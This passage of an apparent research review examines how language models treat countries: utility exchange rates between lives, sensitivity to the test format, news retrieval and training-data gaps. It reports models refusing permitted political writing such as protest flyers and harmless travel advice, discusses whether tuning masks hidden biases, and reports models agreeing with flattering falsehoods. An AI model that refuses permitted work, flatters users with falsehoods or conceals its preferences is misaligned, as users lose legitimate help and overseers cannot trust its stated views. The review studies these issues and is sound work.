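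In another experiment, Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and a GPT-4o model what opinion to hold of each leader, then measured how much the models agreed with false claims. The more favorable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The assigned opinion had much less effect on how the GPT-4o model responded to hostile ones. DeepSeek rejected the hostile claims about Macron and Xi whatever opinion it was assigned.

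A test that uses only hostile statements could therefore miss a preference that flattering statements would reveal. The researchers supplied the opinions in this experiment, so it doesn't show that either model already had them.

### Does GPT-4o value some lives more than others?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that models don't state openly. They gave models many pairs of outcomes and required them to answer only "A" or "B". Some outcomes concerned different numbers of lives in different countries. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much a model valued each outcome, and fitted a curve for each country:

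$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here $U$ is the value the model places on $N$ lives, $a$ measures how much the number of lives matters to its choices, and $b$ is the value it places on a single life in that country. The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. GPT-4o treated about 10 American lives as equal to 1 Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

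Based on the volume of news coverage, we would expect the opposite, since the United States gets far more than any other country. If GPT-4o does have a hidden preference here, it probably didn't come from how often each country is in the news.

The 10-to-1 ratio may also overstate the preference behind it. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. Suppose $b$ is 0.46 higher for one country. One life there then equals about 1.6 in the other if $a$ is 1, and about 10 if $a$ is 0.2. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the model's choices depend little on the number of lives.

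*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much the result depends on forcing a choice. GPT-4o compared lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again valued lives in some countries above those in others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries. The researchers conclude that such preferences are largely products of the test format.

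Other models also tend to take a neutral option when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which wasn't specifically about countries, let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. In concrete scenarios, Llama models mostly picked a side, while small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case.

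These results are a good reason not to treat every forced choice as evidence of a deeply held value. But we would see the same pattern if tuning only hid the bias. If a company trains a model to say that all lives are equal, we would expect the model to choose a neutral option whenever there is one, regardless of what it does when there isn't one. Some real tasks also have no neutral option, such as advising where to send the only available rescue team, where the model has to put one place first.

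GPT-4o therefore treats countries equally when it can openly express neutrality but unequally when it can't, as we'd expect if tuning had masked a bias. Masking also requires that the ranking existed before tuning, which outside researchers can't check because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model.

### The same choice inside a writing task

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. But none of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 15 countries on six traits, including life expectancy, vibes and how cool the people were. The models could reason before choosing, and they answered each question either on its own or while writing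 a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The researchers compared every pair of these settings for each model and trait, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In a separate test of exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, the median change between settings was a factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1.

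All five models favoured rich countries more on the bare question than they did on average, and favoured poorer ones more in the video script. If tuning had only taught them to hide a preference for rich countries, they should have looked most balanced on the bare question and favoured rich countries more in their writing. *The silicon gaze* used bare questions, so its rankings may show GPT-4o-mini at its most favourable to rich countries.

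The pattern could still mean that tuning hides bias. On subjective traits, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards poorer countries overall, so the bare question may have made them look more balanced than they are in ordinary writing. Trhlik and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning introduced these differences between tasks.

### Flyers against some leaders but not others

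A model can also treat countries unequally in what it refuses to write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial models from six companies in March. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about online content, and Meta funds it through a trust. It asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

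The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, where making such flyers is legal.

These averages combine very different models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups (24% and 23%). Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for the restrictive places and 0% for the permissive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%. The table shows how many of five requests for a protest flyer about each leader three of the models refused:

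| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude sometimes said when refusing that it doesn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five about Trump. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, several AI companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the findings.

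The Board also asked for opinions, such as whether the user should support a government. The models declined 41% of these requests for both groups of places, although their refusals on a writing task were unequal. Base models rarely refuse anything, because models learn to refuse in post-training as part of the assistant's role. The unequal refusals must therefore be mostly a product of tuning rather than an old gap that tuning failed to remove, so the difference between the two tasks is not good evidence of masking.

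What a model learned in pretraining could still affect which requests it refuses. A model that has seen many news reports of Thais going to prison for insulting the king may treat a request for a flyer about him as dangerous. Reports of a government's repression would then protect that government from criticism. This is speculation, because the Board examined only the models' outputs and says it can't determine the causes.

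When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting authorities in the permissive places, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against authorities in the restrictive ones. DeepSeek-V3 favoured China's authorities in its answers to all 60 opinion questions about them. The direct test therefore didn't show equal treatment either, which is another reason not to call the result masking.

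### Law, caution or ignorance?

A refusal to criticise a government, or a useless answer about it, can have several causes. They should leave different signs:

| Cause | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Law or company policy | Refusals cluster on restricted subjects and increase when a rule takes effect |
| Caution | Refusals increase when a request seems likely to get someone hurt or cause controversy |
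| Ignorance | Answers are vague or false, including on harmless subjects that the training text rarely covers |

Caution explains the Board's results better than obedience to local law does. Turkey enforces its laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Erdoğan. Taiwan allows such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which are less likely to get someone arrested. When models answered that there was no good reason to protest against the authorities, 57% of their explanations for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places.

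DeepSeek-V3 was probably cautious about Taiwan too, refusing 25% of requests about it and 2.6% of those about the other permissive places. These figures depend on swapping some model names in the Board's table of refusals about Taiwan. The table seems to mislabel the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, since their averages match the rates in the text only after the swap.

Law more plausibly explains Chinese models' answers about China. Rules that took effect in August 2023 ban AI-generated content that harms the nation's image or incites separatism, among other things, and public services must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events and Wikipedia pages that China had censored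 and from Human Rights Watch reports. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and American models than between languages for the same model. Censors had already removed much of this information from the Chinese internet, so the Chinese models may know less, but if that fully explained their refusals, switching to English should have reduced them a great deal. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the new rules, also refused least often. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it less restrictive.

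Pan and Xu also found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive subjects. They take this as evidence that companies restrict sensitive answers to comply with the government. The argument is weaker than it seems, because they had checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about these 30 subjects. Chinese training data probably also covers them better than the sensitive subjects, so gaps in that data could produce the same pattern. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

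Restrictions can also affect harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. An audit that counted this refusal as missing knowledge about China would be measuring a filter instead.

False answers are harder to classify than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This could be an ordinary error, or it could result from training the model to avoid the truth. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. DeepSeek was much newer and far more capable than the other Chinese models, so its errors are less likely than theirs to come from ignorance.

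A base model could help separate ignorance from censorship. If it completes a sentence about Liu correctly but its tuned version refuses or invents an answer, tuning has hidden something the model learned in pretraining. Pan and Xu didn't make this comparison. It should be feasible for at least one Chinese company's models, because Baichuan has published a base model, which Bladon and Bent used in their tests.

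## Can web search, new data or different tuning narrow the gap?

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't have to rely on what its model learned in training. If a user asks about yesterday's election in Malawi, the chatbot can look for a Malawian newspaper's report. That helps only if a newspaper has published one and the search finds it.

### What happens in a web search

The model first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine then retrieves matching pages from its index and ranks them. The chatbot picks some of these pages and writes a summary. Each step can make up for thin coverage in the training text or repeat the problem:

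| Step | How it can narrow the gap | How it can repeat the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model searches in the local language | The model searches in English |
| Retrieval | The index contains recent local reports | The index has few local pages, or local sites block the crawler |
| Ranking | Local reports come near the top | Well-known international sites come first |
| Summary | The answer keeps the local details | The answer merges sources or follows the model's own expectations |

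In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's articles from six BBC services. The chatbots got 79% right in Hindi and 89 to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. In one case, a BBC article in Hindi put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots asked about this in Hindi found English-language pages with a figure of 10 to 12% and gave that instead.

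Over 70% of all errors were retrieval failures, in which the chatbot either found nothing useful or found a page on the same subject with different details. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

Search still helped a great deal. Without it, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points on questions from the US and Canada service. The drop was smallest in Hindi, at 15 points for GPT-5. Accuracy without search was near 60% in Hindi, about the same as in English, so much of the gap between the two languages seems to appear only when the chatbots search.

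The test probably overstates the Hindi problem somewhat. Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more local stories, which the chatbots got wrong more often in every language. The scoring also treats the BBC article as correct, so an answer of 10 to 12% counts as an error even if the shipping sites are right. But the test is too easy in one respect, because every question concerns an event that the BBC reported. It can't show how chatbots handle events that hardly anyone has covered.

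An older study, *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of search on answers about countries more directly. It tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about everyday life in ten countries, with and without search. On questions about Ethiopia, search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search. With search, it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

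Search improved the model's country knowledge but also made it stereotype people more. One question described a person as "a fighter" and let the model choose one of four nationalities or say it was unsure, which was the right answer. With search, the model picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often, probably because web pages repeat the stereotypes. Search made no detectable difference when people from the ten countries rated how culturally informed the model's stories were. The model is now old, and newer ones may handle pages that repeat stereotypes better.

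### Whose reporting the chatbots find

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search a question about each of 1,901 events in nine countries from April and May 2025. For a user in the country who searched in the local language, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The language models' share was lower, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar.

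Most of the shortfall in domestic news therefore came from the search engines, and the language models added to it. Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50% on every system. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares, which suggests that web search can't fully make up for a country having few websites.

Kerche and colleagues counted only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited, but every page that the other models retrieved, so GPT-4o mini's smaller shortfall may partly reflect this difference in counting. They also used French as Haiti's local language, although most Haitians speak mainly Haitian Creole. Domestic sources are not always independent, either. A Venezuelan government site counts as domestic, while a newsroom that Venezuelan journalists run from exile could count as foreign.

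*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined how often AI search systems cite state-controlled news outlets, using a public collection of users' questions and the sources in the answers. When users asked in their country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English prompts did, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

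In the native-language answers, state-controlled outlets got 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State-controlled outlets were cited almost exactly in proportion to their web traffic (1.01 times their share), while commercial outlets were cited much less (0.61 times theirs), so the difference doesn't mean that the systems favoured state media. Paywalls and blocked crawlers could explain the low rate for commercial outlets, though the study didn't test this. Russia and China also account for most of the effect. When each of ten countries counts equally, the data are too sparse to show whether AI systems favour state media. Carragher describes the AI findings as hypotheses to test with later data.

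These results create a dilemma for anyone who wants chatbots to search in local languages. Searching in Hindi would probably bring in more Indian journalism, but searching in Russian would bring in more state media unless the ranking also accounts for who controls an outlet.

Search may also affect which countries are prominent in a chatbot's answers. BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs for News*, used a virtual private network to appear to be in 18 countries and asked three chatbots for "todays news". They collected 972 answers over six days, and the United States was prominent in the answers for every country. They also calculated how far the places in each answer were from the user, treating greater distance as less local news. On a scale from 0 to 1, Argentina scored 0.63 and France 0.25. But Argentina is far from most other countries and France is close to many,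 so an Argentine and a French newspaper with the same share of foreign news would also score differently. The study had no newspapers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots were less local than the local press.

### Who gets news from chatbots

These patterns matter more as more people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% called AI their main source of news. It is a chapter of the Digital News Report 2026, which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

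The growth in chatbot use for news came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that this use wasn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. Some of the fastest growth may therefore be in countries where chatbots find the least local reporting.

Many people use chatbots to interpret the news as well as to find it. Among those who used them for news, 42% asked follow-up questions, 35% got the latest news and 33% asked whether a source was reliable. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users said they always or often clicked through. People may overstate how often they do. Carragher cites an estimate that users click about one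 in twenty AI citation links, though someone who often checks a source may still ignore most of the links.

### Adding local news to the training text

Web search doesn't help when a model answers from memory, so developers might also change the training text. The most direct way is to add local journalism. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues tested this for Norwegian in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, then trained copies of it further on different kinds of copyrighted text. Training on nine billion words of newspapers raised the average score on 28 language tasks by 6.37%, while training on fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

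The copy of the model trained on newspapers had also trained for longer than the original, so some of its gain may come from extra training alone. The result for fiction shows that the kind of text matters too. Copyrighted text helped much less in models that started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained extensively, mainly on English. Local newspapers might therefore add less to a large commercial model than to a small national one. The tasks included grammar and translation, so the average score doesn't show how much the models learned about Norway.

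In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe, then trained others with one continent's news left out and the total amount of text unchanged. Leaving out any continent made a model worse at predicting news from that continent. This is experimental evidence that missing news leaves a gap, and unlike most studies of training text, the experiment varied only news. But it grouped news by where the publishers are, not by which countries they write about, and a model that predicts an article's wording better doesn't necessarily know more facts about a country.

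The team also tried labelling each article with its web address, country and continent. They then asked the same questions about different countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted its preference correctly for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for one trained without them. Labels seem to help a model sort what it has read, but they could not replace a missing continent's news. The web address was the most useful label. Developers could perhaps use such labels to help a model tell state media from independent reporting, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test that.

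### Reweighting and licensing

Training a model more often on existing articles about a neglected country, known as reweighting, is cheaper than collecting new text. It might raise the country's salience, since Chan and colleagues found that small models relied less on a country's familiarity when their training text mentioned countries about equally often. But it would add no new facts and would repeat any slant in the articles.

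Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 articles about a country, 600 of them from state-controlled outlets. If developers give all 1,000 articles five times the weight, state-controlled outlets still supply 60% of the coverage. If they add 1,000 articles from independent newspapers, that share falls to 30%. Nobody seems to have measured how reweighting by country affects a large model's knowledge of countries or its attitude to them.

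Developers could also remove state text from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how that model's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, partly by topic. Filtering by topic can also remove independent reports on the same subjects. For a language with few other sources, this could leave a model with very little text about the country.

Licensing can add independent reporting, but current deals favour the publishers that already dominate. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, the media analyst Ulrike Langer describes a two-tier market in which the large payments go to Reuters, AP, AFP and the biggest publishers. Buying more of the agencies' work could reinforce their focus on what interests customers in rich countries.

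Small newspapers are also hard to license individually, because a few AI developers would have to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. Collective licensing could solve this by having one organisation negotiate for many publishers and distribute the royalties. The RSL Collective is trying to set this up for news. If it succeeds, a newspaper in Malawi could join without having to interest a developer on its own.

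Publishers may still refuse to let developers use their work. After the Norwegian experiment, some rights-holders objected to how their agreements applied to generative AI, and de la Rosa and colleagues had to leave about a billion words of newspapers out of the models they released. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers also reduced the share of copyrighted material in their Norwegian data. *Is Misinformation More Open?* reports that the share of reputable news sites that tell AI crawlers to stay away more than doubled between September 2023 and May 2025. If independent publishers hold back their work and state media don't, collecting more local text could increase the state's share of the training data.

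### Preference data from more countries

Some tuning already targets gaps between countries. Fine-tuning removed most of the erasure in GPT-2's answers about where people live, and instructing Qwen to be neutral weakened its preference for China. A broader approach is to collect preferences from people in many countries, so that American judges or an American model don't decide what a good answer is.

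The best-known collection is PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbots' answers in conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that 600 of them formed representative samples of the United Kingdom and the United States, with 300 people in each. That leaves about 900 people across the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 per country.

Collecting ratings from more people doesn't help if the answers they rate are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide differences in the values people preferred in chatbots' answers. But nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model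 included one with traditional values. Standard tuning methods couldn't learn a preference for such values from the PRISM dataset because its answers varied too little.

When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. A lack of variety among the answers could also affect country salience. If all four versions of a chatbot's story take place in the United States, a judge in Chad can't choose one that takes place in Chad.

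In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used an international survey of values instead of recruiting judges. Language models turned the answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected response, producing about 500,000 comparisons. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to tune separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

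They tested these versions with other dilemmas, such as whether a company should pay equal bonuses or reward performance, and compared the answers with an older survey of managers in each country. The tuning reduced the average error by up to 27.7%. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the tuned models' answers more typical of their country's values. This experiment is evidence that preference data can change whose values a model reflects. But GPT-5 Mini and two other models wrote the training dilemmas, so what those models had learned about each country could have entered the data along with the survey answers.

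These tests measure whether a model agrees with people in a country, not what it says about the country. A version tuned for Zimbabwe could recommend the bonus that Zimbabweans prefer and still not know the country's fertility rate, or never mention Zimbabwe unless asked. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to build reward models for particular countries and also tests for agreement, using PRISM ratings and opinion surveys. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these collections improves a model's country knowledge, salience or valence.

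The results from Ryan and colleagues suggest that little will change unless the preference data include questions about countries. A developer who wants a model to describe countries differently would probably have to decide what the answers to such questions should look like, then collect preferences on them.

### What would count as fair?

Researchers have used at least four targets: accuracy for every country, equal mention, equal tone, and agreement with local views. These targets can conflict even when every sentence a model writes is true.

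Suppose a chatbot writes a review of the year with 20 stories about two invented countries. Country A had 30 major events, 18 good and 12 bad. Country B had 10, of which 2 were good and 8 bad.

| Target | Stories about A | Stories about B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate picture of the year's events | 15 (9 good, 6 bad) | 5 (1 good, 4 bad) |
| Equal mention, with an accurate mix | 10 (6 good, 4 bad) | 10 (2 good, 8 bad) |
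| Equal tone | 16 (8 good, 8 bad) | 4 (2 good, 2 bad) |

The accurate review mentions country A three times as often as country B and makes B look worse. Mentioning the two countries equally often doubles the bad news about B, so giving a rarely mentioned country more coverage could harm its image. Using the same tone for both leaves out six of B's eight bad events and makes A's year look worse than it was.

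Suppose one of B's bad events was the arrest of opposition leaders, and 70% of people in B told pollsters the arrests were justified. A chatbot that matches local views would defend the arrests to users in B. If those people were afraid to criticise the government, or had read only state-controlled news, the chatbot would be repeating the government's position back to them. Matching local views could also teach a model one nation's hostility towards another, which would make its judgements of countries less fair.

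The best target depends on the task. A question about a fertility rate has a right answer, so the target should be accuracy. A request for a story set anywhere has no right answer, so a more equal spread of countries is reasonable, although "equal" could mean per country or per person. Local values should matter most when someone wants advice about their own family or workplace, and much less when the question is what a government did.

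Kerche and colleagues propose that web search draw on a balance of domestic and international sources. That seems better than maximizing domestic news, but the right balance would differ between countries. In Brazil, more domestic sources would usually mean more independent journalists who know the story well. In Venezuela, a user might learn more from exiled reporters and foreign newspapers than from another state broadcaster.
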